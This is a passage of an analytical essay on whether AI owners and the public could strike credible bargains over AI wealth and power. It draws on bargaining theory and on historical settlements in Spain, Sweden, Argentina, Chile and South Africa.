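AI owners could also commit themselves to a bargain by giving up some of their power. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer some of its new strength to a rival, because doing so can prevent an attack. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make matching gains, and sometimes did.

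In the earlier example, the 55% share becomes credible if the public's later chance of winning is at least 40% instead of 20%, because the owners could then expect no more from a confrontation than the 450 the deal already gives them. Giving the public shares in AI companies would help only if it also kept the public strong. Voting shares or ownership of the data centres might do that, but shares that carry only a right to dividends might not, because the owners could still stop paying dividends or issue new shares to themselves.

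An outside enforcer could achieve the same result by making a breach more expensive. If breaking the deal cost the owners 350 instead of 150, they would have no reason to break it, even with an 80% chance of winning. Unlike Fearon's states, the public and AI owners already share courts, tax collectors and police. If these remain independent, much of the commitment problem disappears. But Bandeira (2024) points out that constitutional limits may not restrain a powerful leader when the people who enforce them respond to bribes or threats. AI owners could afford very large bribes, and a government that depended on them for most of its revenue might side with them even without a bribe.

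Owners could instead ask people to trust their record. In their study of England after the revolution of 1688, summarised by PolicyEd, Douglass North and Barry Weingast distinguish between rulers who build a reputation for keeping their word and rulers whom institutions force to keep it. They write that reputation alone has very rarely worked, because rulers eventually run short of money and break their agreements. An AI company that has promised to share its profits could be tempted to break its promise for the same reason during an expensive race with a competitor.

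The prospect of future dealings can't replace an enforcer if a single betrayal can be final. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can deter this by threatening to retaliate, because the victim would be dead. Likewise, workers can punish an employer for breaking an agreement only if the employer still needs them afterward.

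Small steps can help because neither side has to risk everything at once. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, two states bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. They may fight when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it a lot. In Powell's version, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything, very patient states will fight when one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points.

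The weakening side can avoid a fight and still get a bad deal. In Fearon's model, each new demand leaves the declining state no better off than if it had fought, and the rising state keeps everything saved by avoiding war. The equivalent for AI would be a slow loss of jobs and influence in which no single step was worth resisting. Small steps would be worthwhile for the public only if they transferred something to it as the owners' power grew, such as a larger stake each time automation passed an agreed level.

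Both sides would also need a way to check each step. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run inside it, and that a company's power is especially hard to judge from outside when it keeps its best models to itself. Payments tied to electricity use or audited revenue would be easier to verify than payments tied to what a company's AI can do.

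### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

In the examples so far, both sides knew who would gain power. Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that the rules can be fairer when they don't know. According to Wikisum's *Democracy and the market*, a set of student notes on the book, parties that know one of them is stronger choose rules that favour the strong. If they know they are evenly matched, they may fight over the rules and even risk civil war. If they don't know how strong each will be, they choose checks and balances that protect whoever turns out to be weaker, and he considered these the most stable institutions.

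The former communist countries don't fit this theory well. In *The Fourth Wave*, the political scientist Michael McFaul found that democracy emerged in those countries where democrats had a decisive advantage over the old regime, rather than where the two sides were balanced. A government that taxed AI companies firmly while it still had more power than they did might therefore create a more durable settlement than a carefully balanced pact would.

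*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) applies the idea of bargaining under ignorance to the United States and China. In its main example, each country has an even chance of winning a race for a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they can agree to take 5,000 each instead.

The paper assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same to a country, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that scale, 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000. Each country would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and the deal offers each of them fifty times as much. Together they need only 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over.

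That surplus shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus falls to 6,016, and at 99% it is 879. A deal is still possible at 99%, but the stronger side will insist on about 91% of everything. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favour on average, since today's estimate already reflects what both know. News that makes the race more lopsided also reduces the surplus by more than equally likely news in the other direction would increase it. Forethought concludes that both sides should agree as early as possible, even if one is already ahead. The leader may have reason to hold out, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

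Whether an owner prefers the deal depends largely on how they feel about risk. For an owner who values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal. Many people would give up a chance at a second billion to protect the first, but someone who wants to shape the whole future with AI may not.

The argument probably works better among AI companies than between the companies and the public. Nobody knows which company will win, so each has a reason to insure itself by agreeing that the winner will share part of its profits. Owners as a group face less uncertainty, because some of them will probably become very rich whichever company wins. An agreement between companies could still include a payment to the public, but not knowing who will win gives the companies no particular reason to add one.

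Early agreement does nothing to solve the commitment problem. Whoever wins the race can have 10,000 units by breaking the deal and only 5,000 by keeping it. A reader of the summary, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that history is full of powerful parties who dishonoured their agreements. The full paper proposes several ways to prevent this:

- **Balanced growth.** The two sides expand at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. Each must be able to observe the other, and no single betrayal can be decisive. The American and Soviet treaties on nuclear arms relied on satellites and inspections in a similar way.
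- **AI systems that bind their owners.** Each country gives AI systems the power to retaliate against the other's violations, or to damage the country's own assets if it breaks the agreement.
- **A shared enforcer.** The two countries jointly build an impartial military force, controlled by AI systems that uphold the agreement against either of them.
- **Agreements that run out.** The sides settle only the next twenty years or so and then negotiate again. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth.

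Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these arrangements would work, though more hopeful than not. A country might secretly build up the means to break away. Countries would also struggle to check that a rival's AI system would punish its own government. Leaders may find such arrangements too strange and untested to trust. An agreement with an end date could collapse early, because each side would race to be stronger when the talks reopened.

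Forethought suggests that the parties to a deal could jointly design AI systems to enforce it, and that these systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But nobody can yet verify an AI system's motives to that standard. In a domestic deal between owners and the public, the companies that owed the money would probably also build the enforcer. The public would need its own experts, or a system from a developer with no stake in the outcome, before it could rely on AI to collect its share.

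Private contracts are not an easy alternative. An escrow agent, who holds money until both sides have met their terms, can't hold wealth that does not exist yet. Forethought also notes that courts in most common-law countries generally do not let people sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist.

Even an enforceable agreement might be a bad one. People would be making major decisions before they understood what they were giving up, and someone who could no longer earn a living might never recover from a mistake. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. Universal basic capital could have the same result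 if citizens were allowed to sell their AI shares on the first day.

The paper suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they sign it, or capping what they can commit at perhaps 10% of their claim on future resources. It also suggests letting a court or an agreed AI system cancel deals that were clearly unwise when they were made. The cap seems the safest option because it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge the deal later. The power to cancel deals could protect citizens who sold their claims for too little, but AI owners could also use it by arguing years later that they hadn't understood how much they were promising to give away.

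## Can workers and owners bargain over the costs of an economic upheaval?

In October 1977, Spain's government and opposition parties agreed to hold down wages in return for tax reform and more spending on pensions, schools and the unemployed. These agreements, the Moncloa Pacts, settled who would pay for an economic crisis while the country was still negotiating its transition from dictatorship. The wage limit held and inflation fell. Workers waited much longer for the reforms and spending they had been promised, and unemployment kept rising.

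### How Spain reached a deal

Oil prices had soared in 1973, but Franco's last governments subsidised fuel and put off the adjustment. By mid-1977, according to the economist Serrano Sanz, inflation was heading for 40% a year. Spain's foreign debt was twice its currency reserves, the reverse of four years earlier. Unemployment was a newer problem. It had stayed below the average for developed countries until 1976, but farms were shedding workers and emigrants were coming home.

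Inflation of this kind sustains itself. If prices rose 25% last year and every union wins a 25% raise to make up for it, employers' costs rise by about 25% and they raise prices by about as much again. Unions and employers could all stop these increases together without losing much, but a union that stopped alone would take a cut in real pay because prices would keep rising.

Enrique Fuentes Quintana, the deputy prime minister for the economy, first proposed a "social pact" to the left-wing parties and the unions. According to Araya Gómez's *Asegurar el pan y la libertad*, they flatly refused because they expected workers to bear most of the cost. The largest union confederation, the communist-led Comisiones Obreras (CCOO), would talk but would not sign. Fuentes Quintana then turned to the parties and widened the deal to include political reforms. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez lacked a majority.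 According to Fernández Luna's *Fuentes Quintana y los Pactos de la Moncloa* (2021), he would have preferred simply to find the missing votes in parliament, but Fuentes Quintana talked him out of it. Three representatives of each party came to the Moncloa Palace in early October, and the parties signed the economic agreement on 25 October. In the lower house, every party ratified it except the Catalan party Esquerra Republicana, which abstained.

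The signatories were politicians, although the deal was about wages and profits. The new employers' confederation, CEOE, refused to endorse the deal, saying that it had not taken part and that no party represented it. Puente Regidor and Garrido Caballero (2023), in *Estrategias de actuación de los sindicatos y la patronal*, add that the socialist union UGT was reluctant, partly because the talks had excluded the unions, and that the anarchist CNT opposed the deal outright.

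CCOO came to support the pacts after the parties had signed them. Its leader, Marcelino Camacho, who was also a communist member of parliament, argued that they would secure "bread and freedom". Communists remembered how the slump of the 1930s had weakened the Spanish Republic, and they feared a return to dictatorship. Camacho also asked how many workers would risk their jobs for a pay rise with perhaps a million and a half people out of work by the end of the year. Unemployment was already weakening the union's power to push for higher wages, so it gave up less by agreeing to restraint.

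### What each side promised and delivered

Presidencia del Gobierno's *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (1977) let each employer's total wage bill grow by up to 20% in 1978, or 22% including seniority and promotions. The limit matched the government's inflation target rather than the inflation workers had just suffered. The text recommended paying at least half of the increase as an equal sum for everyone, which favoured the low-paid. If prices rose by more than 11.5% in the first half of 1978, the parties could revise the limit.

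Firms that exceeded the wage limit would lose state credit and tax breaks. If they had exceeded it because of union demands, they could dismiss up to 5% of their staff.

In return, the government promised a progressive income tax, a permanent wealth tax and fewer exemptions for companies. Spending on pensions would rise by 30% in 1978, with the smallest pensions gaining most. The state would put 60 billion pesetas into unemployment insurance and create 700,000 free school places in a year. The text set no penalty for failing to keep these promises.

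Cuevas and Pons (2020), in *Why 1977 Was a Turning Point in Spain*, and Serrano Sanz trace what became of the main promises:

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Limit on wage growth in 1978** | Respected |
| **New income and company taxes** | Passed in 1978, but evasion remained high |
| **Value added tax** | Introduced in 1986 |
| **More social spending** | Rose from 59% of the European average in 1975 to 85% in 1980, as a share of GDP |
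| **New framework for workers' rights** | Passed in 1980 |
| **Reform of state companies and energy policy** | Not begun a year later |

The tax reform raised a lot of money, but less of it from the rich than its supporters had hoped. Income tax brought in under 2% of GDP in 1970 and about 5% after the reform, which was half the average for developed countries. Cuevas and Pons cite research concluding that the tax system as a whole did not become more progressive. Most of the redistribution came from public spending.

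By December 1977 a CCOO magazine was complaining that the government had imposed the wage limit by decree while neglecting the rest of the pact. Serrano Sanz suggests that bringing inflation under control weakened the will to reform, because the drawbacks of further changes were then more obvious than the benefits. Fuentes Quintana left the government in February 1978, four months after the signing. Many of the remaining reforms had to wait for the Socialist majority elected in 1982, so workers got part of what the pact had promised them through an election.

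An AI bargain could easily go wrong in the same way if it let owners automate rapidly at once but paid the public dividends only later. The revision clause on prices is the part of the Moncloa Pacts most worth copying. A similar clause could automatically suspend the owners' permits or tax breaks whenever a dividend payment was late.

### What happened to prices, strikes and jobs

Inflation ended 1977 at 24.5%, fell below 20% in 1978 and reached 15% in 1979. The pact doesn't account for all of the fall, because the government had already devalued the peseta and tightened credit in the summer of 1977. Country Studies' *Spain Labor Relations in the Post Franco Period* says the wage ceiling cut purchasing power because it was below the rate of inflation. That is true for 1977's inflation rate, but 1978's was lower, so a worker who received the full 22% allowed came out slightly ahead that year,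 though many received less.

Strikes continued. The number of strikers rose from 3.0 million in 1977 to 3.9 million in 1978, but the working days lost fell from 16.6 million to 11.6 million, so the average striker was out for three days instead of more than five. This fits the advice of the CCOO leader Nicolás Sartorius, who wanted selective, calculated pressure and no general strikes. In 1979 the number of strikers rose to 5.7 million. The sociologist Robert Fishman, whose work Araya Gómez discusses, thinks workers later became more moderate because so many strikes had failed during the slump, not because of the pacts.

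About 1.2 million people lost their jobs between 1977 and 1981, and unemployment reached 21.5% in 1985. A second rise in oil prices, in 1979, caused much of this, and nobody knows how many jobs would have been lost without a deal.

Fernández Luna reports that inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, fell from 0.446 in 1974 to 0.363 in 1980, and attributes the fall to the pacts. I would not rely on that figure as evidence of their effect, because the period starts three years before the signing, includes years of large wage rises, and ends when the new income tax had barely begun.

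### Why restraint needs investment

Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein analyzed such deals in *The Structure of Class Conflict in Democratic Capitalist Societies* (1982). Workers have a reason to leave owners some profit, because profits pay for the investment that raises future wages. But owners may spend the profits on themselves or send them abroad. They will invest only if they expect to keep enough of what the investment earns.

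Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers can show restraint and take 60% of output, or push for high wages and take 80%. In the first year, owners can invest 20 of their profits, which raises output to 180 in the second. (The numbers are invented, and the original model runs over many years.)

| | Workers get over two years | Owners get over two years |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint and investment** | 168 | 92 |
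| **Restraint but no investment** | 120 | 80 |
| **High wages and no investment** | 160 | 40 |
| **Investment, then high wages in year two** | 204 | 56 |

Both sides do better when workers restrain their wage demands and owners invest than when wages are high and owners don't invest. But workers who hold back while owners keep the profits end up with only 120, so they would have to be more than 83% sure that owners would invest before restraint was worth the risk. Similarly, if workers push for higher wages in the second year, owners who invested end up with 56 and those who didn't end up with 60, so owners who expect that push don't invest.

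The last row of the table shows the commitment problem again. Once the factory exists, workers gain by breaking the deal, but they have a reason to keep it because they may need more investment later.

Spain had only half of this bargain. Workers limited their wage demands, but the pacts did not require companies to invest, and the employers' confederation had not signed them. Private investment fell in 1978, when credit was expensive and firms were pessimistic. The state compensated workers instead, through pensions, schools and unemployment benefits. It borrowed much of the money, and public debt rose from 8.5% of GDP in 1977 to more than 45% in 1986. Later taxpayers, who were not represented in the negotiations, paid part of the cost.

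*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) shows that, in its model, a government can redistribute income without reducing investment by taxing the profits that owners consume and giving relief for those they reinvest. But owners who see the tax coming may take their profits out before it takes effect. AI companies currently reinvest on an enormous scale, so such a tax would raise little from them at first and more once they began paying their owners.

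### Sweden's bargain without a crisis of regime

Spain negotiated its economic deal while still writing a constitution. In Sweden, workers and owners struck a similar bargain in an established democracy, without politicians signing on their behalf.

In the 1920s Sweden was one of the most strike-prone countries in the world. In 1931 soldiers shot and killed five people at a workers' protest in Ådalen. The Social Democrats took office the following year, and by the mid-1930s parliament was considering laws to restrict industrial conflict. Neither the union confederation, LO, nor the employers' federation, SAF, wanted the state to write the rules, so they negotiated their own and signed an agreement at Saltsjöbaden, near Stockholm, in December 1938.

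The unions agreed to negotiate before striking and to limit boycotts and other action against people outside a dispute. Employers agreed to give notice of dismissals and lay-offs and to discuss them with the union. They kept the right to hire, fire and direct the work, which LO had conceded in 1906. A joint council would handle disputes over dismissals and stoppages that threatened essential services.

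The agreement itself did not set wages or transfer any wealth, so its value to workers depended on other arrangements. LO accepted new machinery and faster production methods, and expected workers to share the gains through wage bargaining and the welfare state that a friendly government was building. The tax system also came to favour companies that reinvested their profits, much as Przeworski and Wallerstein later recommended.

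Both sides kept to the rules for several reasons. A 1928 law had already banned strikes and lockouts over matters covered by a current contract, and a Labour Court could award damages. SAF could fine member firms that defied its policy, and it compensated those that held out in a dispute. LO gained similar control over its unions in 1941, when new statutes allowed it to withhold support from a union that called a large strike without permission. Both sides also faced the threat of legislation if they failed. Engineering workers still struck for five months in 1945, but Sweden went from one of the most strike-ridden countries in Europe to one of the calmest.

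### Did Swedish employers give in, or get what they wanted?

In *The Democratic Class Struggle* (1983), the sociologist Walter Korpi argues that employers compromised because labour was strong and the Social Democrats had become hard to remove from office. Employers could no longer count on the state's support, and workers could now pursue a larger share through taxes and public spending, with less sacrifice than strikes required. The conflict moved from the workplace to parliament, where workers' greater numbers gave them an advantage.

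The political scientist Peter Swenson disagrees. In *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), he argues that powerful employers themselves wanted centralised bargaining. Exporters had to sell at world prices, while builders, who had no foreign competition, could pay high wages and pass on the cost. Exporters wanted those wages held down. During a long building strike in 1933–34, SAF threatened a huge lockout across other industries, and LO pressed the building workers to settle. Swenson sees an alliance between exporters and the unions in their factories, against high-wage employers and workers elsewhere.

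The timing supports Korpi's account, since the agreement came after six years of nearly unbroken Social Democratic government and a clear election victory in 1936. But SAF had been using mass lockouts to force unions into central agreements since the early 1900s, when labour had no control over the government, which Korpi's account does not explain well. In a 2006 reply, Korpi distinguished employers who push for a reform from those who merely consent to it because the alternatives are worse. With this distinction, the two accounts fit together fairly well, since employers liked central bargaining because it served their interests, but had to accept it alongside an expanding welfare state because of labour's power.

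If Korpi is right, the public needs lasting political power before owners will offer much in an AI bargain. Swenson's argument suggests seeking support from owners who would gain an advantage over other owners from a deal. Companies that buy AI services, for instance, might back a tax on the profits of the few firms that sell them computing power. Such an alliance would probably be easier to build, but its members would have little reason to care about people outside it.

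### Why Argentina could not get a pact

Argentina returned to democracy in December 1983 with a worse crisis than Spain's. Prices rose by more than 600% in 1984. President Raúl Alfonsín wanted unions and employers to agree on wages and prices, but his government first tried to change how unions elected their leaders. The unions treated this as an attack, and the Senate rejected the bill by two votes in March 1984. Long talks on a social pact followed but produced no lasting result.

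In June 1985 Alfonsín's government gave up waiting and froze wages and prices by decree. Monthly inflation fell from about 30% to about 3% within a few months, a faster success than Moncloa's. It didn't last, because unions and companies had promised nothing, and each had good reason to raise wages or prices as soon as the controls loosened, before the next freeze. The main union confederation, the CGT, called thirteen general strikes during Alfonsín's presidency. In 1989 prices rose by more than 3,000%, and he left office five months early.

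Argentina's crisis was obvious to everyone, but the CGT belonged to the Peronist movement, which had just lost the election and stood to gain if the government failed. Spain's communists were also in opposition, but they wanted to prove they were fit to govern and expected to be among the first victims of a coup. Alfonsín also had little to offer in exchange for restraint, because Argentina was struggling to pay its foreign debts. Suárez, by contrast, could pay for pensions and schools by borrowing and by raising taxes, which had been unusually low.

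Brazil's attempts in the same decade failed for related reasons. The militant confederation CUT refused to join a pact that business and rival unions reached with the government in late 1988, and a price freeze replaced the pact about two months later.

### Who could sign for the public?

A bargain over the costs of an upheaval seems to need organisations that can bind their members, a crisis that everyone can see, and something that each side needs from the other. Sweden had all three, although its crisis was constant industrial conflict. Spain's organisations were weaker, but the parties could deliver votes in parliament and the communists could bring the CCOO unions with them. Argentina had the most visible crisis of the three countries but reached no deal, so a severe crisis is not enough. Spain also shows that a crisis helps only while it lasts, since the reforms slowed as soon as the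 danger passed.

Judged by these conditions, a bargain over AI does not look close. The wave of layoffs that people feared in 2026 has not come, so there is no shared emergency. AI companies are few enough to negotiate together, but they have no equivalent of SAF, the Swedish employers' confederation, which could fine a member for breaking with the group. The people likely to lose most include office workers who have never belonged to a union and young people who have not yet found a job. A separate and harder problem is whether owners will still need any of them.

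Spain's transition suggests that political parties could sign on behalf of people who have no organisation. Parties already exist and can pass the necessary laws, and voters can punish them. But the Spanish politicians who accepted the wage limit did not have to live on those wages. If parties negotiate over AI wealth, the people whose incomes are at stake would be safer if they could vote on the final terms.

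## What guarantees did outgoing elites receive, and what did they cost?

Spanish workers accepted wage limits in return for promises that nobody could enforce. Outgoing rulers in Chile and South Africa were more careful and, before leaving office, had their protections written into constitutions that their successors would struggle to change. Some of these guarantees lasted five years and others more than thirty. Those without an end date probably hurt the public most.

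### What each guarantee protects against

Each guarantee answers a particular fear, and somebody other than the incumbents usually pays for it.

| Guarantee | What incumbents fear | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Amnesty** | Trial and prison | Victims and their families |
| **Reserved seats and vetoes** | Losing every important vote | The majority, whose votes count for less |
| **Electoral rules** | Disappearing from parliament | Parties that lose seats under the rules, and their voters |
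| **Property clauses** | Confiscation | People without property, and taxpayers if the state must compensate owners |
| **Protected budgets** | A government that starves the army of money | Users of other public services |
| **Protected jobs** | A purge of officials, police and soldiers | Taxpayers, and people whom the old regime kept out of those jobs |

These protections are common. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, the political scientists Albertus and Menaldo identify 80 transitions since 1800 in which a new democracy began under a constitution written by the dictatorship before it. At least 38 of those constitutions banned retroactive punishment, and at least 42 protected property.

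An electoral rule can be more useful to incumbents than a reserved seat because it looks neutral. Swedish conservatives introduced proportional representation when they widened the vote before the First World War, and it helped them keep seats in both chambers long after most voters had turned against them. This guarantee did fairly little harm to the public, since proportional representation protects any minority, including parties that lose later elections.

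Amnesties are the hardest guarantee to trust. Turkey's generals gave themselves immunity in the 1982 constitution, but voters removed it in 2010, and in 2014 a court sentenced the two surviving coup leaders to life in prison. Their victims got a verdict after more than thirty years, but rulers elsewhere now have less reason to give up power in exchange for a similar promise.

### The rules Pinochet left behind

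General Augusto Pinochet seized power in Chile in 1973. In 1980, 67% of voters approved his constitution in a plebiscite that the military ran under a state of emergency. The constitution allowed the state to expropriate property only at market value and prevented any investigation of how the regime had sold off public companies. Congress could cut the president's spending proposals but could not add to them. The armed forces received 10% of the revenue from the state's copper. The president could not dismiss their commanders without permission from a National Security Council on which the armed forces and police held four seats.

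The constitution also provided for nine unelected senators alongside 26 elected ones. The National Security Council chose four of them, the Supreme Court three and the president two. Changing the most sensitive parts of the constitution required a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If all nine unelected senators opposed a change, reformers would need 24 of the 26 elected ones.

The constitution required another plebiscite in 1988, on whether Pinochet should stay for a further term. To his surprise, 55% voted against him. The regime handed over power a little over a year later, after revising the constitution again.

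Albertus and Menaldo think the regime controlled the terms of the 1989 revisions and gained more from them than the opposition did, though many accounts describe them as a negotiated compromise because experts from both sides worked on them. The opposition gained the repeal of an article that outlawed Marxist movements and the addition of a civilian to the National Security Council. The regime gained limits on the first elected president, who would serve four years instead of eight and could no longer dissolve the lower house. It also gained protections for the military. Changing the law on the armed forces would now take four-sevenths of each chamber, and the military budget could never fall below the previous year's, adjusted for inflation.

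The number of elected senators rose from 26 to 38, which reduced the unelected share of the Senate from about a quarter to a fifth. Albertus and Menaldo count this as a gain for the right, because the map of Senate seats favoured conservative rural areas. The change also weakened the unelected senators, because reformers now needed 32 of the 38 elected seats to overrule them, a slightly smaller proportion than before.

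The most ingenious protection was the electoral system. Each district elected two members, and a coalition won both seats only if it received twice as many votes as the runner-up. If one coalition won 60% and the other 35%, they took one seat each. The right could therefore win half the seats with little more than a third of the votes. The system's designers knew from the 1988 plebiscite that the right had between a third and a half of the vote in most places.

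In the 2001 election the right won 39.1% of the votes and 47.5% of the seats in the lower house. In 1997 the Communists, who belonged to neither main coalition, won 6.9% of the votes and no seats.

### How Chile's guarantees ended

Only one of Chile's main guarantees, Pinochet's command of the army, was set to expire. Politicians removed most of the others one at a time between 2005 and 2023.

| Guarantee | How it ended |
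|---|---|
| **Pinochet's command of the army** | The constitution let him stay until March 1998, when he stepped down and became a senator for life |
| **Unelected senators** | A 2005 reform abolished them, and the last left in 2006 |
| **Commanders the president could not dismiss** | The 2005 reform let the president remove them |
| **Two-seat electoral system** | Congress replaced it in 2015, and the 2017 election was the first without it |
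| **Military share of copper revenue** | Congress voted in 2019 to phase it out |
| **Two-thirds and three-fifths majorities for constitutional change** | Congress lowered both to four-sevenths in 2022 |
| **Four-sevenths majority for major laws** | Congress lowered it to a majority of all serving members in 2023 |
| **Amnesty for political crimes from 1973 to 1978** | It stayed on the books, but judges increasingly refused to apply it from the late 1990s |

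The constitution itself survived, much amended, because voters rejected two proposed replacements, in 2022 and 2023.

The Chilean right agreed to the 2005 reform partly out of self-interest. The president and other officials filled some of the unelected seats, and because Chile had by then elected three centre-left presidents in a row, those seats were about to start helping the centre-left. In return for giving them up, the right asked for a weaker presidency and a stronger Constitutional Tribunal, which it hoped would block any change to the electoral system. Pinochet's disgrace also helped. British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request, and Chilean courts later stripped him of immunity.

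A guarantee that depends on an office can start to benefit the other side when someone new wins that office. If AI companies secured reserved seats on a regulator, for instance, they would care a great deal about who filled those seats ten years later.

Albertus and Menaldo followed thirteen leading figures from the regime, mostly ministers and members of the junta. The heaviest sentence any of them received was four years in prison, for corruption. Their list does not include Manuel Contreras, the head of the secret police, who died in 2015 while serving sentences totaling more than 500 years. The amnesty protected the people who had governed much more than it protected some of those who had carried out their orders.

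### Less poverty, but not more equality

By the official measure of the time, the share of Chileans in poverty fell from 38.6% in 1990 to 13.7% in 2006. The economy grew quickly, and elected governments spent more on targeted help for the poor. Even with the guarantees in place, the first of these governments persuaded one right-wing party to accept higher company and sales taxes in 1990.

Incomes did not become more equal. Albertus and Menaldo report that the Gini coefficient, on a scale of 0 to 100, was in the mid-forties when Pinochet took power and in the low fifties when he left. Ten years into democracy it was above 55, and it returned to the low fifties only in the late 2000s. In 2005 the richest tenth had 41 times the income of the poorest tenth. Total taxation kept shrinking as a share of the economy. The most progressive tax reform since Pinochet came only in 2014, when President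 Michelle Bachelet raised company taxes, aiming to collect an extra 3% of GDP.

It is hard to say how much of this the constitution caused. Albertus and Menaldo also blame the opening of trade and finance, which hurt unskilled workers. But the guarantees hindered the obvious remedies, since Congress could not increase social spending on its own and unions could not bargain above the level of a single company.

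Chile's transition suggests that a society can greatly help its poorest members without changing the guarantees that protect wealth. Likewise, a settlement over AI could pay for a decent basic income and leave ownership as concentrated as before. Whether that counts as success depends on whether people want a share of AI wealth mainly to live on or also as a source of power.

### Joe Slovo's offer

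Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority denied the black majority the vote. The government began talks with the African National Congress (ANC) in 1990, but by late 1992 they had stalled. Joe Slovo, chairman of the South African Communist Party and a former leader of the ANC's armed wing, proposed a way out. In *Negotiations* (Slovo, 1992), an article for a party journal, he asked what the movement could safely concede.

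*Winning democracy in South Africa* (Dixon, 1992) quotes the two most controversial proposals. One was a "sunset" clause that would require the winner of the first election to share power in proportion to votes for a fixed number of years, without letting the minority paralyse the government. The other would give existing officials, police and soldiers job security or retirement pay.

Slovo argued that the government could no longer rule in the old way, but that the ANC had not defeated it and could not expect to seize power soon. He expected the ANC to win a free election, but its opponents would still control the army, the police, the courts and most of the economy immediately afterwards, and could use them to bring the new government down. Transforming those institutions would be "a process not a lightning flash". In the meantime, he thought it made sense to give the less extreme people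 in them a reason not to join the hard-liners.

We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* explains that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over. Slovo thought it better to work with the old officials than to have them sabotage the new government.

Slovo told critics who wanted to hold out for better terms that the ANC might not be any stronger in two years, because the economy was deteriorating and it would become harder to keep people mobilised as their lives got worse. He told The Independent that he judged each concession by whether it would permanently block further progress. He could therefore accept sharing power temporarily, but not permanently.

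ANC militants called the proposals "monstrous". Pallo Jordan, a member of the ANC's National Working Committee, said the movement would be "building its own funeral pyre" if it protected the security forces, because leniency emboldens repressive armies. Other critics objected to how the leaders were negotiating. *Sell-Out, or the Culminating Moment?* (Cronin 1994) quotes an old man who thought everyone was supposed to inherit the new South Africa, "but none of us understands the debates." In November 1992, the ANC's leaders nevertheless adopted a strategy based largely on Slovo's paper, and the country held its first democratic election in April 1994.

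### What expired in South Africa

Power-sharing was due to last five years. Any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 could claim cabinet posts. The outgoing National Party won 82 seats, so its leader, F.W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The party left the government in 1996, partly because the final constitution would not extend power-sharing beyond 1999. Without a veto, the party had less influence in the cabinet than either side had expected.

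Albertus and Menaldo take a darker view of the settlement. They say the old regime was largely "in the driver's seat" and in effect had a veto over the design of the new institutions. They also point out that provinces and local governments gained powers that let whites resist redistribution. These features outlasted the cabinet seats, which suggests that the seats were the most visible concession but not the most important one.

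Officials, police and soldiers from the apartheid regime kept their posts at first, and the new government paid their salaries. Between 1996 and 2001 a committee of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant people amnesty from prosecution if they fully disclosed what they had done and had acted for a political purpose. It refused most of the roughly 7,100 applicants, many of whom were ordinary prisoners with no political motive.

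South Africa's victims gave up the chance of a trial in exchange for the truth, but the threat of prosecution had to be real for perpetrators to come forward. Prosecutors pursued very few of those who had not sought amnesty or had been refused it. In 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into claims that officials had deliberately blocked such cases.

### The property clause

The property clause, section 25 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, has no end date. It allows the state to expropriate property for a public purpose or in the public interest, which includes land reform, but requires "just and equitable" compensation. Courts must weigh market value alongside other factors, including how the owner acquired the property.

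The ANC promised to redistribute 30% of farmland within five years, but it missed that deadline and later ones. Most estimates put the land transferred through state programmes at around a tenth of white-owned farmland by the late 2010s. The agricultural economists Wandile Sihlobo and Johann Kirsten estimate about a quarter, because they also count private purchases by black buyers and claims that the state settled in cash.

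The property clause was probably not the main reason land reform in South Africa was slow. In 2017 an official panel chaired by the former president Kgalema Motlanthe concluded that corruption, weak administration and a lack of political will had held it back more than the need to pay compensation had. For years the government bought land only from willing sellers, although the constitution never required this.

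In 2021 the ANC tried to amend section 25 to permit expropriation without compensation, but the amendment fell well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Parliament then passed an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which Ramaphosa signed in January 2025. It allows the state to pay nothing in some cases, such as when an owner has abandoned the land.

More than thirty years after the first democratic election, South Africans are still arguing about what the guarantee means. The dispute reached the High Court in Cape Town on 3 August 2026 (Institute of Race Relations, *IRR Legal challenges Expropriation Act*, 2026). The institute is challenging the Expropriation Act alongside the Afrikaner lobby group AfriForum and the Democratic Alliance, which is itself part of the coalition government (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). AfriForum argued that section 25 has no category of expropriation without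 compensation (Nemakonde, *Expropriation Act case*, 2026). The state's lawyers replied that the challengers had misread the section (Nemakonde, *Expropriation Act*, 2026).

Owners also had an unwritten protection, the threat to move their money abroad. Bedasso (2014), in *Political transition in a small open economy*, argues that this threat was credible and made democracy easier for South Africa's elites to accept, much as Carles Boix's argument about mobile wealth would predict. Bedasso adds that inequality must not be too high, because very poor voters have less reason to moderate their demands to keep capital in the country. AI companies could make the same kind of threat, and no legislature can set an end date for it.

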